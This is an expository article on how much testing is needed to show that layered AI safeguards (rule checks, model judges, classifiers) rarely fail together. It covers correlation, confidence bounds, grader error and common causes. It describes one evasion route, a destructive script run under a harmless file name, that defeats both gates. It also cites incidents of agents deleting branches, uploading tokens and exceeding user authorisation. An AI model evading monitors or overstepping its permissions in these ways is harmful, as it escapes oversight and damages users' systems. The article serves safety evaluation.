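# How much testing can show that AI safeguards rarely fail together

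## What it means for safeguards to fail together, and how rare that must be

Developers of AI systems rarely trust a single mechanism to prevent harm. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, then add classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs, fixed rules that block certain actions, other models that act as judges, and sometimes a human reviewer. Each mechanism is called a layer, or safeguard, and the layers protecting one system make up its stack. Engineers call this strategy defence in depth, and it is much older than AI. Developers hope that one layer will catch what another misses. Safety depends on how often all the layers miss at once, a rate that is hard to measure because it ought to be very low.

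One reason to layer safeguards is that, as Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, no known technique guarantees that an AI system stays safe, and catastrophic risks call for more reliability than any one technique is likely to supply. Developers now say much the same. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed-off environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring under defence in depth.

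Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in 10 billion times. Layering appeals because ten mediocre safeguards seem to combine into an excellent one. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the rate stays at 1 in 10 and nine of the ten techniques add nothing. Real stacks fall somewhere between these two figures, which differ by nine orders of magnitude, and few developers have said where. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

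### An agent behind two gates

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. Before an action runs, a rule check can compare its text with a list of forbidden patterns. If nothing matches, a second model, the judge, reads the action and decides whether to allow it. The action runs only if it passes both checks. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checks of this kind, with 174 patterns in the rule check and commercial language models as judges.

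On most actions, the gates have nothing to catch. A demand is an occasion on which something harmful would happen unless a layer stops it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, gives examples from an internal incident log: an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and another attempted migrations against a production database. The term "demand" comes from reliability engineering, where it is used for systems that act only when certain conditions arise. Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) works through the example of a nuclear power plant's safety-protection system.

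A layer misses a demand when it fails to stop the harm. A joint failure occurs when every layer misses the same demand, and the joint failure probability is the chance that this happens on a demand drawn from a stated source.

The definition of a miss must cover cases where a layer returns "ask a human". Yang's gates could return this verdict, and one judge did so on 47 of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. That judge's miss rate was 1.4% with those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% with them counted as misses. The right count depends on whether somebody is there to take the referral and refuse the action. In the running example nobody is, so a referral that lets the action proceed is a miss.

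The stated source of the demands matters just as much, because a layer's miss rate depends on the demands it is given. A system's operational profile is the distribution of demands it meets in real use, and a failure rate measured on another distribution may be badly wrong for it. Yang's rule layer missed about 6% of the harmful actions in two collections of test cases and 53% in a third, which covered cloud infrastructure that the rules had not been written for. The higher miss rate came from the different cases, without any attacker involved.

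Deployed systems also differ from the simple picture in how their safeguards are connected. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies permission rules before a model classifier, as in the example, but many of those rules grant permission. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. If one of those actions is harmful, a single mistaken rule is enough to let it through, and there is no second miss probability to multiply by. The mathematics below applies only to harms that must get past both gates.

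### The correlation between misses

Let p₁ be the probability that the rule check misses a demand and p₂ the probability that the judge misses it. Independence is the condition under which the chance that both miss is simply p₁ × p₂. In general there is a second term:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

φ (phi) is the correlation between the two misses. Suppose each layer scores 1 when it misses and 0 when it does not. The covariance of the two scores is P(both miss) − p₁p₂, the amount by which the probability of a shared miss exceeds the independent prediction. Each score has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging this gives the formula. The formula is exact and holds regardless of why the misses coincide.

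Suppose each layer misses 1 demand in 1,000, so that p₁ = p₂ = 0.001. If φ = 0, the joint failure probability is 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. If φ = 0.01, the second term adds 0.01 × 0.000999, or about 10 in a million, bringing the total to about 11 in a million. Joint failure is then about eleven times as common, even though the correlation is close to zero.

| φ | Joint failures per million demands | How often the judge misses, given that the rule check has missed |
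|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

The last column is perhaps the easiest way to think about φ. In a million demands the rule check misses about 1,000. An independent judge would miss one of those. At φ = 0.01 the judge misses eleven, which undermines the claim of 1 in a million, but it still catches the other 989. So a correlated second layer can be well worth having. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) makes the same point about stacks that defend against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals).

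A few shared failures are enough to produce a correlation of this size. Suppose the agent writes a destructive script to a file and later runs the file under a harmless name. If both gates see only the final command, it contains nothing for the patterns to match or the judge to flag. A single condition that makes several layers miss at once is called a common cause. If one occurred in every 100,000 demands here, it would add 10 joint failures per million. For comparison, Yang measured correlations close to zero between the rule layer and the judges, but a median correlation of 0.43 between pairs of judges.

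Correlation also reduces how much improving each layer helps. If both miss rates fall tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, the joint rate falls a hundredfold under independence. If φ stays at 0.01, the joint rate falls only about elevenfold, to just over 1 in a million.

φ can reach 1 only when the two layers have equal miss rates. If one layer misses 1 demand in 1,000 and the other misses 1 in 10, φ can be at most about 0.095, which it reaches when the worse layer also misses every demand the better one misses. A reported correlation of 0.09 between these layers would therefore look mild, even though the worse layer also missed nearly every demand the better one missed.

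The second caution, which Alotaibi and Ahmed stress, is that both layers must face the same input. An attacker who beats the first layer with one prompt and the second with a different prompt has shown that each can be beaten, but has not shown a joint failure. Layers that run in sequence raise a related problem because an earlier layer may change what a later one receives. In the running example, the rule check passes the action along unchanged, so the identity holds as long as the tester also records the judge's verdict on actions that the rule check stopped.

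The miss rates in the worked example are low by current standards. Anthropic reported that its classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user authorised. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later, larger test in which the classifier let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 11%. If each layer missed 1 demand in 10, it would take six fully independent layers to reach a combined miss rate of 1 in a million.

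Multiplying miss rates also appeals to people who must produce evidence because it seems to require far less testing. A few thousand tests can provide useful evidence about a rate of 1 in 1,000, whereas a rate of 1 in a million calls for millions. Multiplying two rates of 1 in 1,000 gives a joint rate of 1 in a million, but this holds only if φ is very nearly zero, and checking that also takes many tests. If φ is 0.01 instead of 0, the expected number of shared misses in a million demands rises from one to about eleven. Unless the tester can easily obtain many demands that the rule check misses, verifying independence takes about as much testing as measuring joint failure directly.

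### Per demand and per request

A figure such as "1 in a million" means little without its denominator. Demands arise from only a minority of requests and actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible, including actions such as sending an email to a customer. Actions that would do serious harm if nobody stopped them are presumably rarer still.

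If 1 request in 10,000 is a demand, a system with no safeguards causes harm on 1 request in 10,000. Adding a stack of safeguards that fails on 1 demand in 100, which is poor, lowers the rate to 1 request in a million. A failure rate of 1 in a million could therefore describe this stack, if counted per request, or one ten thousand times better, if counted per demand. Rates per request also change when the mix of users changes, even if the safeguards stay the same.

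The rate per request still matters, because it determines how many people get hurt. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. The volume has probably grown since: BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reported the company's new user count in July 2026, against some 700 million weekly users a year earlier. The expected number of harmful events per day is

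requests per day × share of requests that are demands × joint failure probability per demand

The system meets 250,000 demands a day, given 2.5 billion daily requests and the assumed share of 1 in 10,000. At 1 joint failure per million demands, harm gets through about once every four days. At 11 per million, it gets through nearly three times a day, or about a thousand times a year. If the rate were instead 1 per million *requests*, harm would get through 2,500 times a day.

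Measuring joint failure also requires a rule for what counts as one demand on the safeguards. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another route, and the system hands over to a human only after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. One bad plan can therefore place many demands on the safeguards, and each demand is another chance for them to fail together, so the rate of joint failure can be low per action but noticeably higher per task.

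A joint failure probability of 1 in a million demands is a reasonable target against which to test the available methods. Two layers that each fail once in 1,000 demands would meet it if their failures were independent, and it is not excessive for the largest services, given how many demands they handle. It is not a regulatory limit, and the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish typically set no explicit numerical threshold for risk. A developer would claim to meet the target in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

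### The rate and the confidence in it

Such a claim contains two probabilities that people often confuse. The first is the joint failure probability, which depends on the stack and the demands it receives. Nobody knows its exact value. The second is the assessor's confidence that the value is below some bound. In "below 1 in a million, with 95% confidence", the 95% is the assessor's confidence, not how often the stack works, and more testing raises it without making the stack any safer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) uses ε for the failure rate that the engineers aim for and θ for the assessor's confidence, before testing, that they have achieved it.

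The 95% can be read in two ways, both of which Salako and Zhao describe. In the frequentist reading, it describes the test procedure, in which a stack whose true failure probability was worse than the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. In the Bayesian reading, it is the probability the assessor assigns to the failure rate being under the bound, given the test results and the assessor's prior beliefs. The frequentist reading needs no prior beliefs, but it does not give the probability that this particular stack meets the target.

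A stack can easily do well in testing and still fail far too often. One that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, a thousand times the target rate, will pass a test of 100 demands without a joint failure about nine times in ten.

The remaining 5% of doubt can matter more than the bound. Suppose an assessor assigns a Bayesian probability of 95% to the stack failing on exactly 1 demand in a million, and 5% to some overlooked common cause making it fail on 1 in 1,000. The assessor's probability of joint failure on the next demand is then 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 51 in a million. Nearly all of that comes from the possible overlooked cause.

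## What a run of tests without failure proves

Suppose a tester puts n demands through the whole stack and none ends in joint failure. Let p be the joint failure probability, and treat each demand as an independent draw. One demand then passes safely with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, that probability is tiny and a clean run would be very surprising. The tester therefore rules out every value of p that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The borderline value is the 95% confidence bound, which solves

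(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean demands needed to claim a rate below p:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so n is about 3/p. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Rate claimed | Clean demands needed (95%) | Demands needed with one joint failure (95%) | Clean demands needed (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
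| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 2,995,731 | about 4.74 million | about 4.61 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3.0 billion | about 4.74 billion | about 4.61 billion |

Engineers have used this calculation on real safety systems. In *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2020) describe the computer-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its final version went through 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the formula requires, to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 demands at 99% confidence.

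Good stacks often fail the test. A stack that fails on exactly 1 demand in a million has only a 5% chance of handling 3 million demands without a failure. A stack with a failure rate ten times lower still fails the test about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a stack needs a failure rate nearly sixty times lower than the one its developer hopes to claim. An assessor with well-founded prior beliefs about the stack may need fewer tests, but the claim then rests partly on those beliefs.

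### When a failure turns up

After a single joint failure, the claim can still be supported, but it takes more testing. The chance of at most one failure in n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which drops to 5% when n is about 4.74/p. A claim of 1 in a million therefore takes 4.74 million demands with one failure, instead of 3 million with none.

The tester has to decide beforehand how many failures to allow. Suppose the tester planned to run 3 million demands without failure, sees one failure, and continues to 4.74 million. The stack then has two chances to pass. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in a million, it passes 7.6% of the time, so the tester can no longer claim 95% confidence.

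The Clopper–Pearson interval extends the same reasoning to any number of failures. If x failures occur in n demands, the one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which x or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n demands fail. A two-sided interval puts 2.5% at each end, and its lower limit is the value of p at which x or more failures have a 2.5% chance. The method is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation. Its intervals contain the true rate at least as often as stated.

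Anthropic's classifier let through 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands. The one-sided upper limit on the miss rate is about 12.7%, not far above the observed 11%. Estimates are much less precise when failures are rare. One joint failure in a million demands gives a two-sided interval from 0.025 to 5.6 per million, with the upper end more than two hundred times the lower.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the interval to the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. At a low temperature, a setting that makes the model's word choice less random, the model gave no harmful answers, and the lower limit was zero. At a higher temperature it gave four, and the limits jumped with each one.

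They used the two-sided bound, which needs about 3.7/p failure-free demands at 95% confidence, compared with 3/p for the one-sided bound. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *Letter to the Editor*, prefer the one-sided bound for safety claims because people relying on a system only need assurance that its failure rate is low enough.

### Testing the layers one at a time

Testing the whole stack takes three million demands, and testing each gate separately seems to require far fewer. A run of 2,995 demands without a failure supports a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for the rule check, and another 2,995 do the same for the judge. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in a million from 5,990 tests, about one five-hundredth as many.

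Each bound comes from a procedure that is right 95% of the time, so two separate procedures are both right about 90% of the time. Confidence in the product is higher than that, because the product can be below 1 in a million even when one of the two bounds is wrong.

If the layers are independent, confidence in the product goes up. For p₁ × p₂ to exceed 1 in a million, p₁ + p₂ must exceed 0.002, because two numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal. The chance that neither run contains a failure is then at most 0.999⁵⁹⁹⁰, or about 0.25%, so the tester can claim with about 99.75% confidence that the product is no more than 1 in a million. Harris and Soms (1980) worked out confidence limits for independent components in general in *Optimal Upper Confidence Limits for Products of Poisson Parameters*. When neither run contains a failure, their method gives a 95% limit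 of about 2.24/(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of tests on each layer. Here that limit is about 1 in 4 million.

These results all assume that the layers fail independently. Bishop and Povyakalo asked what failure-free tests of the components prove when the assessor assumes nothing about how their failures are related. In the worst case, both layers miss exactly the same demands. Each test of either layer is then a chance to find a demand that both miss, so 5,990 layer tests count as 5,990 tests of the whole stack. The 95% upper bound on the stack's probability of failure per demand is 3/5,990, or about 1 in 2,000.

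The same test results therefore support a bound of 1 in a million if independence is assumed and 1 in 2,000 if it is not. The second bound is 500 times weaker, the same factor by which assuming independence reduced the number of tests. It also requires the tester to draw separate demands for each layer. If both layers face the same 2,995 demands, the second run may add nothing, and the bound is 1 in 1,000.

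### The NASA analysis

Aviation faced this problem decades ago because its requirements are far stricter than 1 in a million. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. If one copy were tested, the average wait for the first failure would be 1,141,550 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

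Even that first failure would be weak evidence. They calculated that a tester should wait for three failures to tell software that meets the requirement from software ten times worse, with a small chance of error either way. With 10,000 copies, the wait would be 342 years.

Redundancy does not solve the problem. Butler and Finelli considered a system that takes a majority vote of the outputs of three separately written programs, so it fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. Narrowing that range requires measuring how often two programs fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the system directly.

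Programs can also pass a long run of tests even if their failures are not independent. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, so if failures were independent, the programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no shared failures, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments can disprove independence in very reliable systems but can never confirm it.

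Their expected test times apply less directly to AI safeguards because they assumed software that responds to about ten inputs a second. A limit on failures per mission is much harder to verify when a mission contains hundreds of thousands of inputs. When they supposed that the system handles only one input a day, but still took a tenth of a second to test each input, the expected test time fell from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years.

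The running example is closer to that slower system, since the claim is per demand and the tester can run many copies at once. If the two gates take one second per demand, 3 million demands take 35 days on a single copy, and 3 billion take the same time on a thousand copies. So a developer can probably run the tests, but finding millions of suitable demands and correctly judging how each one ended is much harder.

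### Whether software has a failure rate at all

Some engineers object to the whole approach. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not fail at random as worn-out hardware does, and that its chance of success is rarely the same from one run to the next. One of their examples is a program whose counter overflows, so it works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

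IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, includes a table of how many demands a system must handle without failure to qualify for each safety level. The strictest level for systems that act on demand allows between 1 failure in 100,000 demands and 1 in 10,000, and the table gives 300,000 failure-free demands as the requirement at 95% confidence. Even that level is less strict than a limit of 1 in a million. The aviation standard DO-178C, by contrast, does not allow engineers to derive a failure rate for software from the rigour of its development.

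Littlewood and Strigini reply that Daniels and Tudor conflate misuse of the method, doubts about whether the model fits, and shortage of evidence. They write that leaving dates out of the tests of a date-dependent program is a textbook mistake. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, examines each of the examples and finds that they violate the model's assumptions. The counter program carries its state from one run to the next, so its runs are not independent trials. The leap day falls outside the conditions under which anyone tested the program.

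The replies are convincing on the mathematics. A program can behave identically every time it meets the same input and still have a failure rate, because chance determines which inputs arrive. Both sides agree that testing before release cannot establish the extremely low failure rates sought in aviation. But the objection still has some force in practice, because a tester may not know whether the statistical model's assumptions hold. Ladkin himself mentions a ship whose radar stopped working when experimenters jammed the satellite navigation signal. The manufacturer had believed that the radar did not use that signal, but one small component did. Such hidden dependencies are a serious concern for AI safeguards, because language models respond to wording, language, formatting and everything earlier in a conversation.

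### Conditions on the demands and the system

The formula assumes that the test demands resemble the real ones. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) defines statistical testing as testing with randomly generated cases that have the same probabilities as in actual use. Difficult cases written by experts may be excellent for finding faults, but testing with them does not meet this definition.

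The bound can be far too low if the mix of tests differs from the mix of real demands. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example with 3,000 failure-free tests divided among five classes of demand. One class received only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If real demands follow the same mix, the 95% confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand is 1 in 1,000. If that class makes up 10.2% of real demands, the bound rises to about 40 in 1,000, because six tests without failure cannot rule out a 39% failure rate within the class at 95% confidence, and 39% of 10.2% is about 40 in 1,000.

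They also show that extra tests can limit the damage. Adding 300 tests to the neglected class brings the bound down to about 2.2 in 1,000, and adding 300 to every class restores the original figure. This works only for classes the tester has thought of. If a kind of demand never appears in the tests, the stack might miss it every time, so the bound cannot fall below that kind's share of real demands. If 1 demand in 100,000 involves a destructive script hidden behind a harmless file name, and the test set contains none, no number of other tests can support a claimed failure rate of 1 in a million. Attackers make this worse by choosing demands they expect to get through.

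The trials must also be independent of one another, which is different from independence between layers. Developers often produce large test sets by rewording a smaller number of cases. Suppose a tester turns 3,000 scenarios into 3 million demands by writing each in 1,000 ways. If all the versions of a scenario succeed or fail together, the test contains only 3,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in a million. In general, if demands come in groups of k that share an outcome, the bound is k times as large.

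An agent's memory can also make trials depend on each other. Ladkin's remedy is to start every trial from a known state, which for a coding agent would mean restoring the files and the conversation history. But real demands often arise late in a long session, after the agent has read many files and perhaps been refused several times. If every test starts with an empty session, the trials may be independent but unrepresentative, so the tester also needs to draw the starting states from real use.

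When Nazeri and colleagues draw many answers to one prompt, the draws are independent because the model generates each answer separately, but the resulting bound holds only for that prompt.

The formula also requires that the stack stay the same. If the stack's failure rate drifts during the test, a run without failures bounds the average rate over the run, which may differ from the rate of the released version. If the developer replaces the judge or edits the rules afterwards, the tests do not bound the new stack's failure rate without some argument that the change did not raise it.

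Repairing a failure also changes the stack, so the repaired stack needs to be tested on fresh demands. A developer who adds the missed case to the classifier's training data has fitted the stack to the test. Rerunning the same 3 million demands would then probably produce no failures, even if the stack still failed on many similar cases.

Butler and Finelli considered whether engineers could avoid starting again by projecting the improvement from each repair. In one program they examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet their aviation requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

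### The grader

The last condition is that the grader recognises every joint failure. At Sizewell B this was fairly easy, since every simulated emergency should have shut the reactor down. It is much harder to decide whether an AI system's answer gives real help to somebody building a weapon, or whether an agent's command exceeds what its user wanted. Volume is also a problem, because a person who spent one minute on each of 3 million demands would need 50,000 hours. Developers therefore tend to use models as graders. Nazeri and colleagues allow the grader to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and their bounds apply to whatever that grader labels harmful.

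Suppose the grader overlooks a share m of joint failures. The tester then sees failures at a rate of p(1 − m) instead of p. A clean run shows that p(1 − m) is below about 3/n, so the bound on p itself is

p < 3 / (n(1 − m))

If the grader misses a fraction m of joint failures, the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − m). It doubles if the grader misses half of them and becomes ten times larger if the grader misses 90%. In the second case, supporting a claim of 1 joint failure in a million demands would take 30 million demands with no detected joint failure.

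The tester seldom knows m. In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) studied tests in which some failures go unnoticed. They found that the usual calculation overstates confidence, and that more testing may not raise it as high as an assessor wants without very strong assumptions about how the grader detects failures. If there is a real possibility that the grader cannot recognise a certain kind of harm at all, a longer run without detected failures does not reduce that possibility.

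A grader's general accuracy can be a poor guide to m, because m concerns only the cases that every layer has missed. Suppose the judge and the grader each miss 1% of harmful actions. If their misses were independent, the grader would miss 1% of the actions that got past the judge. But with a correlation of 0.43, the median Yang found between pairs of model judges, the grader would miss about 44% of them, and the bound would grow by a factor of 1.8. If the developer grades with the same model and the same instructions as the judge, m could approach 1, and the test would show no failures almost regardless of how many harmful actions the stack let through.

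Mistakes in the other direction create work for reviewers. A grader that wrongly reports a joint failure on 1 demand in 1,000 raises about 3,000 false alarms over 3 million demands. At the target rate, those demands would include about three real joint failures. Someone has to check every alarm, and a tired reviewer who dismisses a real failure increases m.

A tester can estimate m by mixing known joint failures into the material the grader sees. The zero-failure formula applies here too. If the grader catches all of 59 planted cases, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the grader misses fewer than 5% of cases like them. The planted cases need to resemble real joint failures, but a stack that rarely fails supplies very few examples to copy.

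## Experiments on whether separately built layers miss the same cases

Testing each layer separately gives a bound 500 times stronger if the layers fail independently than if nobody knows how their failures are related. In the 1980s, software engineers hoped that majority votes among separately written programs would make critical systems reliable, and their calculations also assumed independent failures.

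### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from a single specification. The program reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The tests were different for each version so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them.

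Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times as many as the roughly 126 expected if the versions had failed independently. On two of the tests, eight versions failed at once.

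The overlap varied greatly between pairs. One version from the University of Virginia failed 323 tests, and a version from the University of California at Irvine failed all of them too. The Irvine version failed only 936 tests in total, so chance would probably have produced no shared failures. Another pair, with 2,297 and 9,656 failures, shared 52, against about 22 expected by chance.

Adding a second version still helped. The published counts imply that a single version failed on about 700 tests in a million on average, and that two versions picked at random failed together on about 13. In a stack of safeguards, where only one layer has to catch each case, that would reduce misses fiftyfold. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been nearly two thousandfold.

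About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more versions. For example, the program had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. This can happen in two ways, and more than one student overlooked the same one. The mistake caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. The students had not copied each other, and Knight and Leveson had taken care to remove ambiguities from the specification. They attributed the mistake to a poor grasp of the geometry.

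These were short programs for one problem, mostly written by people with less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software, and they stressed that it did not make multiple versions useless. But it does undermine the argument that two safeguards must fail independently because different people built them.

### Hard cases as a source of correlation

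Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already offered a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* defines θ(x) as the probability that a program chosen at random from all those competent teams might write for a given job fails on demand x. θ(x) varies because some demands are harder than others.

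Suppose two teams work independently, so that the developer ends up with two random draws from the collection. On a particular demand x, the chance that both programs fail is θ(x)². The joint failure probability is the average of θ(x)² over all demands, which is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the joint failure rate that independence predicts. The second is the variance of the difficulty across demands, which can't be negative, so the actual joint failure rate is at least as high as that rate, and equals it only if every demand is equally hard.

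Suppose each of two layers misses 1 demand in 1,000 overall, and all the misses fall on a group of hard demands. The table shows what happens as that group gets smaller.

| Share of demands that are hard | Each layer's miss rate on hard demands | Joint failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 |
| 1% | 10% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 |

The layers have the same overall miss rate in every row, and different teams built them without contact. On any given hard demand, whether one layer misses has no effect on whether the other does. Their misses are correlated because a miss by the first layer is a sign that the demand was hard, and the second layer is more likely to miss hard demands.

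Hard demands also make further layers less useful. In the row where 1% of demands are hard, a third layer of the same kind catches only 90% of what the first two miss, because only hard demands reach it. A joint failure rate of 1 in a million takes four of these layers, but would take only two if they failed independently.

In 1989 Littlewood and Miller extended the model to layers built by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty of each demand for methods A and B, the joint failure probability is

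E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be negative, because demands that are hard for one method may be easy for the other. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard for the rule check and 1% are hard for the judge, and that each misses 10% of its own hard demands and nothing else. Both then fail on 100 demands per million if the same demands are hard for both, 50 if half of the hard demands are shared, 1 if the overlap is what chance would produce, and none if there is no overlap.

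*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes this last kind of arrangement as even better than independence. This is a good reason to combine safeguards that work in different ways. But the models don't show how much a particular combination achieves, because θ(x) is an average over programs that nobody has written, and a developer has only one stack. The pairs in the radar experiment differed enormously from one another, although the same process produced them all.

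### The floor set by a shared cause

Some demands may be so hard that every layer is certain to miss them. Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed safety architecture for generative AI, treats this case separately. Suppose a shared cause arises on at most a fraction γ of demands. When it is absent, the layers fail independently, with miss rates of at most ε₁, ε₂ and so on. Then

P(all layers miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ε₂…εₖ

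The first term covers the worst case, in which the shared cause defeats every layer whenever it arises. If the script is run under a harmless name once in 100,000 demands, and each layer otherwise misses 1 in 1,000, the bound for two layers is about 11 joint failures per million demands. A third layer lowers it to just over 10, and adding more layers cannot lower it below 10.

To certify from these assumptions that the joint failure probability is no higher than a target δ, the developer must show that γ is no larger than δ and that the product of the miss rates is no larger than (δ − γ)/(1 − γ). If the target is 1 in a million and the shared cause arises once in 2 million demands, half of the allowed failure probability is left for coincidental joint failures. If the shared cause arises more often than once in a million demands, lowering the layers' miss rates can't meet the target.

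This limits how low a failure rate the developer can certify. The real rate may be lower, because one of the layers might still catch some demands when the cause is present, but the developer would need evidence of that. Adding a layer that the cause does not affect would lower the limit, because the cause would no longer be common to the whole stack.

Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, definitions of what is harmful, and infrastructure among the reasons that layers fail together. Dung and Mai looked for shared causes of failure by comparing seven methods of training or designing AI systems to be safe with seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model learning early in training to feign good behaviour, or applying what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way.

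Three methods shared almost all of their weaknesses: training on human ratings, training on another model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three fit easily into how developers already train models, which is partly why the same conditions threaten them. Debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, seemed to complement representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity directly. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. They judged whether each condition could defeat a method but did not estimate how likely the condition is, so their analysis suggests where to look for γ but does not give a value for it.

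Some of these causes also don't fit a rate per demand very well. A disguised script affects only some demands, but a model that had learned to fake good behaviour would have that problem on every demand, and even a million tests of it would cover only one model.

### Rules and judges on the same actions

The 2026 experiment with an agent's gates is the closest thing to Knight and Leveson's test for the running example. Yang gave a rule layer and four model judges the same 1,119 agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. They did not see each action's written description, because 126 of the 560 descriptions contained a word that revealed the answer. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates.

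| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rule layer and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

These figures count a referral to a human as a catch. The two judges missed the same action almost five times as often as they would have if their misses were independent, so the second judge stopped only about half of what got past the first. The rule layer and the judge missed the same action at very close to the rate expected if their misses were independent.

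Yang turns such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the stack's typical miss rate, that would produce the joint miss rate observed:

n = ln(P_joint) / ln(g)

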